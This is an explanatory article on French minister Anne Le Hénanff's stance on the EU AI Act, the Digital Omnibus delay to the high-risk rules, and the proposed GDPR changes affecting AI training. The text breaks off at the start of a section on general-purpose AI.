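# Anne Le Hénanff on applying the EU AI Act and on the Digital Omnibus

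## What did the AI Act require, and what did the Digital Omnibus propose to change?

Anne Le Hénanff has been France's minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs since October 2025. She came from the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, and works under Roland Lescure, the economy minister. A month after she took office, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, before most of its rules applied.

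A minister delegate in France has no ministry of her own. She handles the subjects that a decree assigns to her, on behalf of the senior minister and with that minister's civil servants. Within France, she can prepare bills and decrees and steer public programmes. On EU legislation, the ministries first agree on a single French position under the prime minister's authority. She can then defend it in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws. France has one of the 27 votes, and a law of this kind needs the support of at least 15 states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France's large population therefore gives it influence, but it cannot block a law alone. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and the European Parliament must also approve it.

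France cannot write its own exceptions either, because the AI Act is a regulation, which binds companies directly in every member state. The European Union's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), the French text of the Act, explains in its opening recitals that uniform rules let AI products circulate freely, and that member states may not add their own restrictions unless the Act allows it. French officials call the law the "RIA", for *règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*.

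### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates. It places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

The Act bans a short list of practices outright, such as using techniques that work below a person's awareness and distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The next tier is high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and assess the system against these requirements before selling it. Customer-service chatbots face lighter transparency rules, which require that people can tell they are dealing with a machine.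 The Act places almost no duties on spam filters or most other software in use.

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways, and which one applies affects the timetable. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists existing product laws, and a system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device.

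A provider may decide for itself that a system used in an area listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. A tool that converts CVs into a common format could qualify for this exemption, but one that profiles candidates could not. Under the 2024 text, the provider had to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

Providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products, have separate duties that apply whatever the eventual use. They must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The most powerful models count as posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must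 also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises compliance with all these duties. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model is responsible for the tool, while the provider remains responsible for the model.

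These rules were to start in four steps. In the original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, the bans and a duty on companies to give their staff adequate knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") applied from 2 February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later. The general start date, which covered the high-risk uses in Annex III and the transparency rules, was 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in Annex I products were to apply from 2 August 2027.

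### Why companies were waiting for standards

The Act requires high-risk systems to have representative training data and an appropriate level of accuracy, but it gives no figures or test methods. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, has to work out which groups of applicants the data should cover, which error rates to measure and what evidence would satisfy an inspector.

Harmonised standards are meant to answer such questions. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, draft them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have reason to think otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that complies without one must make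 its own case, which an authority may reject.

Standards can also affect who checks a product. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied the harmonised standards for that product. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements, or "common specifications", which the Commission can issue as a substitute. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer has to pay for an outside assessment.

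In November 2025, less than nine months before the AI Act's main start date, the standards for high-risk systems were not ready. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission warned that their absence could raise compliance costs considerably and slow innovation. The Commission also pointed to missing guidance, some of which it had to write itself, and to governments' delays in designating the national authorities that would enforce the Act.

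### The AI omnibus

In Brussels, an omnibus is a single proposal that amends many provisions or several laws at once. The Commission published two for digital law on 19 November 2025. Some French Senate papers give the date as 11 November, but the proposals themselves are dated 19 November. The first, the AI omnibus, amends the AI Act and a small part of EU aviation law. The French government sent it to both chambers of parliament on 20 January 2026, according to the cover page of the French version, the European Commission's *train de mesures omnibus numérique sur l'IA* (2025).

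The Digital Omnibus's central proposal was to tie the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision confirming that adequate support for compliance was available. The duties would begin six months after the decision for Annex III uses and twelve months after it for Annex I products. If the decision came too late or not at all, the duties would begin on fixed cut-off dates.

| Rules | Start under the 2024 Act | Start under the November 2025 proposal |
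|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission's decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |

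The longest possible delay was therefore 16 months for Annex III uses and a year for products. The trigger would have had no effect on Annex III uses if the Commission made its decision after 2 June 2027, because the cut-off date would have come first. Even without harmonised standards, the Commission could have counted common specifications or its own guidelines as adequate support. Parliament and the Council later dropped the trigger, and the amending law of 8 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead.

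High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a later start date would exempt more systems. The Commission proposed to state explicitly that if one unit was lawfully sold before the start date, later units of the same type and model would also be exempt, provided the design stayed the same. For example, a recruitment tool launched in October 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first day under the original timetable. With a start date of 2 December 2027, the company could keep selling the unchanged tool to private employers without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The effect depends on how often providers redesign their software and on what counts as a significant change.

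The proposal did not redraw the tiers. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's commentary, describes the amendments as confined to timing and procedure. That is fair for the list of banned practices and for the technical requirements on high-risk systems, but several of the other changes removed or moved duties:

- Companies would no longer have to ensure AI literacy among their staff. The Commission and the member states would have to encourage them to do so.
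- Providers that judged their Annex III system not to be high-risk would no longer register it in the EU database. They would still have to document the judgement and show it to national authorities on request.
- The AI Office would become the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. AI in Annex I products would stay with national authorities.
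- Providers and deployers of any AI system or model could, exceptionally, process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The 2024 Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.
- Simplified paperwork and lower ceilings on fines, until then reserved for small and medium-sized enterprises, would extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category.
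- The Commission would lose its power to make codes of practice for general-purpose models binding across the EU, and its duty to issue a standard template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale.
- More companies could test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and the AI Office could run an EU-level "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting for trying out new systems before launch.

Under the AI Act, providers already decided for themselves whether the exit from Annex III applied, and they would continue to do so. The proposal would remove the database entry through which outsiders could learn that a company had used the exit. A briefing for the European Parliament by Niestadt (2026), *Digital Omnibus on AI*, records opposition to this deletion from the EU's data protection authorities, consumer and civil society groups, and European doctors. The European Economic and Social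 Committee, an advisory body that broadly supported the proposal, also objected to leaving the classification purely internal.

The AI Office's new role would move work from national authorities to the Commission. For example, the AI Office would supervise an assistant that the French company Mistral builds on its own model, while French authorities would normally still supervise a recruitment tool that another French firm builds on Mistral's model. The Commission estimated that its new tasks, including the sandbox, would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, and that it could fill 15 of those positions by redeploying existing staff.

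The Commission estimated total savings for businesses and administrations at between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. According to Niestadt, it attributed the largest part, €222.75 million, to ending the literacy duty, and between €68 million and €204 million to the delayed high-risk timetable.

The Commission published these estimates without a full impact assessment, the study that normally accompanies major proposals. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for the timetable, since others proposed alternatives within months. The technology industry association CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates instead of the trigger, and telecoms operators wanted the duties to start one year after the standards were available. The options differ in how much certainty they give companies and how long they leave the public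 without the high-risk safeguards.

### The data omnibus

The second proposal deals mainly with data law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) presents it as a set of technical amendments meant to bring immediate relief to businesses, administrations and citizens. Le Hénanff usually means this text when she speaks of the "omnibus numérique", although the name can cover both proposals.

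The most contested parts of the Digital Omnibus amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, or "RGPD" in French), the EU's main privacy law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)* (2025) lists new rules on pseudonymised data, meaning personal data whose direct identifiers have been replaced but which can still be linked to a person using further information. Under these rules, the same data could count as personal for a company that holds this further information but not for one that cannot identify anybody. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the Council's May 2026 draft deleted this test.

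Two further changes directly affect AI. The first sets out how companies could rely on "legitimate interest" to develop and run AI systems with personal data. This GDPR ground allows processing without consent when the company's interest outweighs the person's. People would keep a right to object. The second adds an exemption for sensitive data that remain in an AI system's datasets. According to the European Parliament's French summary, *Simplification du cadre législatif en matière de numérique* (2025), the exemption covers developing and operating AI in general, provided companies take steps to avoid collecting such data and to remove them.

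The remaining changes are more administrative. Companies would have to notify authorities only of data breaches likely to create a high risk for people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. They would file cybersecurity reports through a single entry point instead of separately under several laws. Internet users could refuse or accept cookies with one click and store their choice in the browser. The Commission would merge several laws on data sharing into the Data Act and let governments demand data from businesses only in public emergencies.

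## Why did she support delaying the high-risk rules?

On 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission published its two proposals, Le Hénanff said she supported postponing the high-risk rules. She was in Berlin for a summit on European digital sovereignty. A leaked draft of the AI omnibus had already shown the rules moving from August 2026 to December 2027.

Le Hénanff said that "the AI Act now comes with too many uncertainties" and that these were slowing innovation, according to Armangau and Genovese's *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). She added that the United States and China were leading the AI race and that "we" could not risk hindering "our companies".

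Le Hénanff asked for a 12-month pause, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. She was joining an existing campaign. Germany had already made the same request, and Sweden and Czechia had argued for months for a later start, while Spain and the Netherlands opposed one. Earlier in 2025, about fifty companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and TotalEnergies, had asked the Commission for a two-year pause. ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reports that the Commission refused because the deadlines were legally binding. For Annex III uses such as recruitment, the Commission's proposal allowed a delay up to four months longer than the one she requested.

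### Her case and Wildberger's

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, supported the delay at the same summit, but for a different reason. He favoured a "learn-by-mistakes" approach, in which companies build products first and then closely examine how they work and whether they are safe. "We do not rule out ex ante [in advance] all the risks," he said.

Wildberger objects to the design of the high-risk rules, which require a provider to assess its system before selling it. Le Hénanff's complaint about uncertainty is narrower. Good standards and guidance would resolve it, and the rules could then apply as written. Wildberger's objection would remain, because companies would still have to do the checks first.

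His approach works best when a product's maker notices mistakes and can fix them. That is doubtful for software that ranks job applicants. An applicant wrongly ranked low may never learn why they didn't get an interview, and the employer may look only at the top of the list, so neither is likely to report the mistake.

The second half of Le Hénanff's argument, about the American and Chinese lead, brings her closer to Wildberger. That lead will not end when Europe publishes its standards, so anyone who thinks it justifies a delay in 2026 could use it to justify another in 2027, or permanently lighter duties.

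### Would a delay remove the uncertainty?

Le Hénanff was right that companies lacked information they needed. The recitals of the European Union's amending law give much the same reason for the delay: standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Denmark complained about this in *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), the Council of the EU's collection of written remarks from 21 governments.

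A delay gives the Commission and the standards bodies more time, but does not ensure that they finish. The Commission's movable start date partly addressed this risk, because the duties would begin early only if the Commission had confirmed that support was available. But companies would not know the date. Germany told the other governments that the idea went in the right direction but risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". It preferred a fixed 12-month extension for all high-risk systems. If the movable date stayed, Germany wanted clear criteria for judging whether the support was adequate, and a stronger role for national governments in that judgement. Denmark, Estonia, Ireland and Sweden also backed fixed dates.

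France Digitale, an association of French start-ups, considered the AI omnibus generally good for start-ups but opposed the movable date, because companies needed legal certainty and a date to plan around. It also wanted the Commission's guidelines as soon as possible, ideally at least six months before the high-risk rules took effect.

These objections do not apply to the pause that Le Hénanff requested in Berlin, because it had a fixed length. But even with a fixed date, a company may still not know how to comply.

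Austria suggested an alternative: applying the requirements on time and delaying only the penalties. In the meantime, authorities could have given guidance and asked companies to correct problems without fining them. This would have kept the safeguards and removed the most immediate financial risk. But companies would still have had to meet the requirements without an agreed way to prove that they did, and cautious customers might have refused to buy from them.

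### Would it help European companies compete?

The claim that uncertainty was slowing innovation is harder to check, and Le Hénanff gave no figures in her reported remarks. The letter from the fifty companies is evidence that they found the timetable difficult, but they also stood to save money from a pause. The Commission's estimate of the savings from a later start covers only the cost of complying, so it is weak evidence of how many products companies abandoned or postponed. A delay also hurts companies that had already paid to be ready for August 2026, because they lose their advantage over rivals that waited.

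The comparison with the United States and China is the weakest part of the argument. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. An American company selling recruitment software to French employers has the same duties as a French competitor and benefits from the same delay.

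There are better versions of her argument. A French start-up usually sells in Europe first, so it has to deal with the EU's rules while it is still small, whereas an American start-up can grow at home first. Compliance also costs a small company more in proportion to its revenue, but that is a reason to help small companies in particular, and the delay helps companies of every size.

If she meant the race to build the largest AI models, the delay does little for Europe. The delay covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

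### The objection about lost protection

Members of the European Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that they feared the Commission's plan would open a "Pandora's box", expose consumers to more risk and mainly benefit large American technology companies. They suggested that these companies had been stalling to avoid complying. Three NGOs wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that the changes went "far beyond mere simplification". Euronews (2025) reported that Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

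Much of this criticism concerned the wider package, including the changes to data protection law. Reyna's phrase goes too far as a judgement on the delay alone, because European companies had campaigned for a pause and French start-ups supported the new dates. But the delay does mean that people who apply for jobs or loans must wait 16 months longer for safeguards that were due in August 2026 under the 2024 Act.

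The wait could be much longer for systems already on the market at the start date, which are exempt. Spain objected that the exemption left these systems without effective oversight, and proposed that all of them comply by 2 August 2030. The adopted law keeps the exemption as the Commission proposed it.

Two French senators, Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026), took a position between Le Hénanff and her critics. In *L'omnibus numérique européen*, a report for the Senate's European affairs committee, they accepted that companies needed a delay with fixed dates. They also saw the delay as a sign that the Commission had failed to plan ahead for a complex and fast-moving sector. They argued that the EU should not rewrite its rules in a hurry under lobbying from the large platforms.

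### What France asked for in the negotiations

The negotiators soon stopped disagreeing about the start date. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, put fixed dates into its second draft compromise in February. Parliament chose the same dates on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). In November, members of groups from The Left to the liberal Renew had signalled that they would vote against the Commission's proposal, but by March few members opposed Parliament's amended version of the AI omnibus.

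MLex's *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* reports that France looked for allies to separate the urgent delay from the other amendments, so that governments would have more time to reform the Act more deeply. This suggests that the French government saw the delay as a first step. The attempt failed, since the adopted law contains both the delay and the other amendments.

On other points France wanted to keep duties or add to them:

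- **AI literacy.** The Commission proposed to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI. France, Belgium, Malta and Spain insisted that the responsibility stay mainly with companies, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*. France Digitale had welcomed the end of the duty. Under the adopted law, companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which is less than ensuring it.
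- **Penalties.** The Act's article on fines mentions only some of its obligations. France feared that companies would conclude that they could breach the others without paying. It asked for a recital confirming that national governments could set financial penalties for those breaches too.
- **Sexual deepfakes.** Morin-Desailly and Daniel name France as one of the countries behind the Council's push to ban AI systems that produce "nudified" images of people or child sexual abuse material. Belgium and Slovenia attributed the initiative to Spain. The senators reported that only the first ban had survived the negotiations, but the adopted law includes both.

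France also asked for a smaller simplification, which was to remove duplicate codes from the procedure for authorising the bodies that assess medical devices containing AI. All of these were positions of the French government, and they do not show what Le Hénanff argued personally.

The hardest dispute concerned AI in products. Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A of Annex I, covering goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer have applied directly to those products, and each sector's own law would have had to cover AI. According to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), the Cypriot presidency told governments in April that there was "no support in the Council" for such a radical change.

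IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that talks later that month broke down over this question. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that European companies that "did their homework" now faced "regulatory chaos". The negotiators had already agreed on the new dates, but the old dates remained law until the negotiators settled everything else.

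They reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Only machinery moved to Section B. For the other products, the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

### Her testimony of 20 May 2026

Two weeks later, Le Hénanff commented on the deal before a National Assembly commission of inquiry into France's structural dependence on foreign digital technology. She spoke under oath, as witnesses before such inquiries must. The commission's chair, Philippe Latombe, had invited her and David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, to conclude a series of nearly fifty hearings.

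In her opening statement, after mentioning Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, she said she was pleased that the AI omnibus negotiations had succeeded and made it possible to delay the high-risk rules, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026). She called the delay a "mesure qui était attendue par l'écosystème français et européen" (a measure that the French and European technology sector was waiting for). EU ambassadors had approved the deal a week earlier, but the European Parliament had not yet voted on it.

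Her statement about the sector is accurate for the fifty companies and France Digitale. It does not address the critics' question of who would bear the risk during the delay. The critics did not dispute that companies wanted one.

The delay also fits awkwardly with the rest of her testimony. She told the inquiry that digital sovereignty included enforcing Europe's own rules and guaranteeing fair competition. She also called for a "European preference" in strategic sectors such as AI and cloud computing, based on criteria such as where a supplier has its headquarters and stores its data. Such a preference would favour European suppliers over American ones, while the delay applies equally to both.

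### Adoption and the final dates

Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. That was 146 fewer votes in favour than in March. Parliament adopted none of the amendments to the deal tabled by two groups on the right, the Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026).

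The Council adopted the law at a meeting in Luxembourg on 29 June, according to its *Voting result* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) includes statements that Belgium and the Commission asked to add to the minutes. France added none. Belgium supported the law but regretted the delay to the rules on marking AI-generated content, which now give providers with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission was "deeply concerned" about having to issue guidance by 1 August 2027 on how the high-risk requirements fit with product laws, and warned that such an early deadline could make the guidance less reliable.

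The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III uses. In February, Finland had warned that companies needed to know the requirements "well before August 2026". For eight months after the Commission's proposal, companies had to either prepare for a date that would probably change or risk not preparing in the expectation that it would.

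The table shows when a French firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, a high-risk use under Annex III, would have to comply under each text. The decision in October 2026 is hypothetical.

| Text | The firm's compliance date |
|---|---|
| AI Act as adopted in 2024 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's proposal, if the Commission confirmed on 1 October 2026 that support was available | 1 April 2027 |
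| Commission's proposal, if the Commission made no such decision by 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Law adopted in July 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The Commission's proposal would have guaranteed the firm only six months' notice, while the adopted law gave it more than 16 months. If the standards on data quality and accuracy come out in the spring of 2027, the firm will have about half a year to test its software against them and fix any problems. If the standards still aren't out in December 2027, the duties will begin anyway, and the firm will have to use its own methods to convince the authorities that its rankings are accurate enough.

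## How far would she loosen data protection for AI?

The AI omnibus became law in July 2026, but the data omnibus is still under negotiation, and Le Hénanff has been more cautious about it. She has answered questions about it twice, four months apart, from Cyrielle Chatelain, a Green member of the National Assembly.

At the economic affairs committee on 13 January 2026, Chatelain said that Europe could be proud of the GDPR but that the omnibus might undermine it, and asked Le Hénanff for her position. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026), Le Hénanff replied in one sentence that the omnibus aimed to simplify the rules on AI and data protection to make French companies more competitive against "géants américains" (American giants). She did not say whether it would weaken the GDPR. Chatelain had asked about data centres and the social network X at the same time,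 so the short answer may reflect the format more than a firm view.

In her opening statement at the hearing of 20 May, Le Hénanff said the government was paying particular attention to the balance between simplification and data protection. Chatelain, by then the rapporteur of the inquiry into digital dependence, asked whether the Commission's text struck that balance and, if not, what France wanted to change.

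This time, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, Le Hénanff said that France "ne partage pas pleinement" (does not fully agree with) the proposed revision on personal data, because the change was "pas si légère" (not so slight). She was still convinced that the rules needed simplifying, but would not defend simplification "à n'importe quel prix" (at any price). She and Lescure had met the employers' federations Medef and CPME a few days earlier, and both federations had asked for simpler rules.

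The two answers are compatible, since a minister can support the aim of a proposal and object to part of it. In May she acknowledged a drawback she had not mentioned in January. She presented the reservation as France's and the belief in simplification as her own, and added that her ministry in particular was attached to the GDPR.

### When would a health file stop being personal data?

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about a person whom somebody can identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. Narrowing this definition would therefore remove all of the law's protections from some data.

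Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its patient files with codes. One entry describes patient 4821, a diabetic woman born in 1971 and admitted on 3 March 2026. The hospital keeps the list that links codes to names and sends the coded file to a software company, which wants to train a model to predict which patients will need to come back. The company doesn't have the list and knows nothing else about the patients. An insurer with the same file could search its claims for a diabetic woman born in 1971 who entered hospital on that day, and find her name.

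Under the Commission's proposal, each organisation would apply the test to itself:

| Who holds the coded file | Can it identify the patient? | Is the file personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes, with its list of codes | Yes |
| Software company | No | No |
| Insurer | Yes, by matching the file with its claims | Yes |

The software company could then train its model without meeting any GDPR condition. It would have no GDPR duty to secure the file or report its theft, and patients would have no GDPR rights against it. This is a large change for health data, which the GDPR forbids using unless one of a few exceptions applies. The proposal also specified that data would not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient, such as the insurer, might be able to identify somebody.

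The EU's Court of Justice had already confirmed the basic idea that pseudonymised data can stop being personal for the organisation that receives them, as Wery (2025) explains in *Pseudonymisation*. The software company might therefore fall outside the GDPR even without the omnibus.

As Le Hénanff summarised it, the Commission argued that the change would give companies flexibility and make pseudonymised data easier to use. This argument has some merit. A company that cannot identify the people in its data cannot show a patient her own file, so some GDPR duties make little sense for it. A hospital may also refuse to share useful data if its lawyers cannot agree whether the GDPR would bind the recipient.

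Le Hénanff objected that pseudonymised data can still cause harm if somebody steals them or matches them with other files. Earlier in the hearing, she had said of cyberattacks on ministries that some thefts may be harmless on their own, but that attackers can combine stolen data.

In the example, thieves might steal the coded file from the software company and buy a leaked copy of the insurer's claims. They could then name the diabetic patient, although the software company never could. The proposed test is based on the company's own means of identifying people, so it largely leaves out this risk. The objection is strongest for detailed records, where a birth year, a date and a diagnosis may be enough to single someone out, and weaker for data that contain only an age group and a region.

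Keeping the present definition would not fully meet her objection, though, because the Court's ruling would still apply. Requiring anyone who holds pseudonymised health data to secure it, even if it does not count as personal data for that holder, would address the risk of theft directly, but Le Hénanff did not propose this.

French patients' associations share her concern. France Assos Santé's *Omnibus numérique* (2026) warns that the omnibus could weaken some of the GDPR's protections and create new uncertainty about patients' rights.

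### The Senate's opposition

At the same hearing, Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chair, told Le Hénanff that the Senate had asked France to leave the definition unchanged, and asked whether she agreed. She said she had not known that the senators had taken a position, but that their text did not really surprise her. She promised that her ministry would study it closely.

Latombe was slightly premature, because the text was still a proposal from the Senate's European affairs committee and did not become a resolution of the whole Senate until 19 June. Even so, the accompanying report by Morin-Desailly and Daniel, which the committee had registered on 13 May, was a week old and dealt with one of the main laws in Le Hénanff's portfolio.

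In the Sénat's *Résolution européenne sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen* (2026), the senators opposed changing the definition because they thought the change went further than the Court's recent rulings on pseudonymised data, would make serious abuses possible, and would not give companies the legal clarity they expected.

The last reason is that the Commission's proposal could undermine its own aim of simplifying compliance. If the status of a file depends on who holds it, that status can change when the holder's circumstances do. If the insurer bought the software company, the coded file could immediately become personal data, and the software company would need a legal basis for holding it. Companies would have to keep checking what they could find out about people, and a mistake could put them in breach of the GDPR.

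The senators sometimes overstated the change. The summary of their committee's report, the Sénat's *Omnibus numérique européen* (2026), describes the change as removing pseudonymised data from the definition of personal data. But the hospital's copy would have remained personal data, because the hospital holds the list of codes.

The resolution also covers other parts of the omnibus that affect AI:

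- The senators opposed widening the GDPR's definition of scientific research to include research with a purely commercial purpose.
- They rejected any privilege for AI in the use of personal data unless sufficient safeguards came with it.
- They wanted to remove the Commission's proposed power to set criteria for pseudonymised data itself.

They supported some of the proposals, such as the longer deadline for reporting data breaches. The resolution invites the government to defend these positions in the Council, but does not bind it.

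### Why legitimate interest matters for training AI

When data count as personal, a company needs a legal ground to use them. For training an AI model, the practical choice is often between consent and legitimate interest.

If a developer training a chatbot on public posts by 20 million people relies on consent, it has to ask each person and leave out everyone who does not reply. If it relies on legitimate interest, it has to weigh its own interest against theirs, but it can then use all the posts except those of people who object. Most people will do nothing in either case, so the choice of legal ground largely determines how much data the developer gets. Objections made after training achieve less, because it is hard to remove the influence of particular posts from a trained model.

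In May, Chatelain said that the omnibus would extend legitimate interest to AI training, and that Meta had already used French people's data on this ground. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI providers often rely on legitimate interest today, but that its use for training has been legally contested. The new GDPR article on AI would remove much of that doubt, so a company that already trains on personal data would mainly benefit from a lower risk of losing in court.

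The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, sees the article as much more than a clarification. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that it would automatically put an AI company's interest above people's rights, including those of people who had never been its customers. Schrems called it the "biggest gift" that member states had ever made to large American technology companies. The group also complains that the safeguards in the governments' version, such as the right to object, already exist in the GDPR.

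"Automatically" is open to dispute because, as Cornelißen describes it, the article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, which involves weighing both sides' interests. If courts kept insisting on a genuine weighing, the article would change less than noyb fears. If they took the article as a sign that AI companies should normally win, objecting would be the main protection left to most people.

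noyb also makes an economic argument that bears directly on Le Hénanff's answer in January. It says that most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with American ones, so the largest American companies would gain most. This is plausible for companies such as Meta and Google, which have collected their users' data for years. A European developer without a social network would also benefit from clearer rules on public web data, and it can less easily afford a long lawsuit. But the same rules would apply to its American rivals, so the article would not by itself make European companies more competitive against them.

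Le Hénanff has not publicly taken a side on legitimate interest. At the January hearing another member, Louise Morel, said that X collected public posts by default to train its chatbot, Grok, and asked how the government would guarantee explicit consent before AI systems used people's data. Le Hénanff condemned what was happening with Grok and cited the criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes, but did not address consent.

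This leaves a large gap in her position. Her objection to the new definition matters most for coded records, such as hospital files. It matters little for chatbots, which developers train largely on web text that includes people's names. For those models, the important question is legitimate interest.

### What she left open in May

Le Hénanff told the inquiry that France's position on the definition was not final. The government had expressed reservations, talks were continuing, and she expected France to clarify its view in the following weeks.

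Chatelain asked for a short note on France's position and its concerns about the omnibus. Le Hénanff agreed and said the note would cover France's risk-based approach, legitimate interest and the right of access, but could not give a firm view on the definition.

The right of access lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them and obtain a copy. It is one of the few ways for a person to learn whether an AI developer holds their data. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for requests they consider abusive. Le Hénanff said that France broadly supported the Commission's measures on access. Chatelain replied that the measures tended to restrict the right, and called for a debate between government and parliament.

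Latombe pointed out a financial reason for France to resist another part of the omnibus, which would move the rules on cookies into the GDPR. He said the Irish authorities would then take charge of cases that the French data protection authority, the CNIL, now handles, and the fines would go to Ireland's budget. Le Hénanff had told the inquiry that the CNIL had imposed €750 million in fines since 2022, and that the prime minister wanted to spend such money on protecting ministries from cyberattacks.

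No later statement by Le Hénanff on the data omnibus is known. It is unclear whether the inquiry received her note or what France argued in the Council after May.

### Where the data omnibus stands

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They kept the GDPR's current definition of personal data and added wording to clarify pseudonymisation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the addition as a set of standards for pseudonymising data.

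This result fits Le Hénanff's reservation, but it is weak evidence of French influence. The Council's negotiators had dropped the new test well before October, and in May she still said France's position was unsettled. The new test also had supporters outside the Commission. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification and that the omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

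The governments kept the Commission's proposal to write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a legal basis for AI training, and noyb names Germany among the supporters. The chatbot developer in the example would therefore gain an explicit legal basis for using its 20 million posts. The software company would still have to rely on the Court's ruling to argue that the hospital's file was not personal data for it.

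None of this is law yet. Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission, and Cornelißen reports that it expects to do so in February 2027. In early October, the political camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). On 19 November, a year after the Commission published the proposal, a broad coalition that included the French human rights league, the LDH, urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

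## What safeguards does she want for general-purpose AI?

In 2026 Le Hénanff spoke mainly about punishing harmful uses of AI and making Europe less dependent on foreign models. The AI Act's own safeguard for general-purpose models, by contrast, is a set of duties on the companies that develop them, including American and Chinese companies that offer them in Europe.

### What model developers must do

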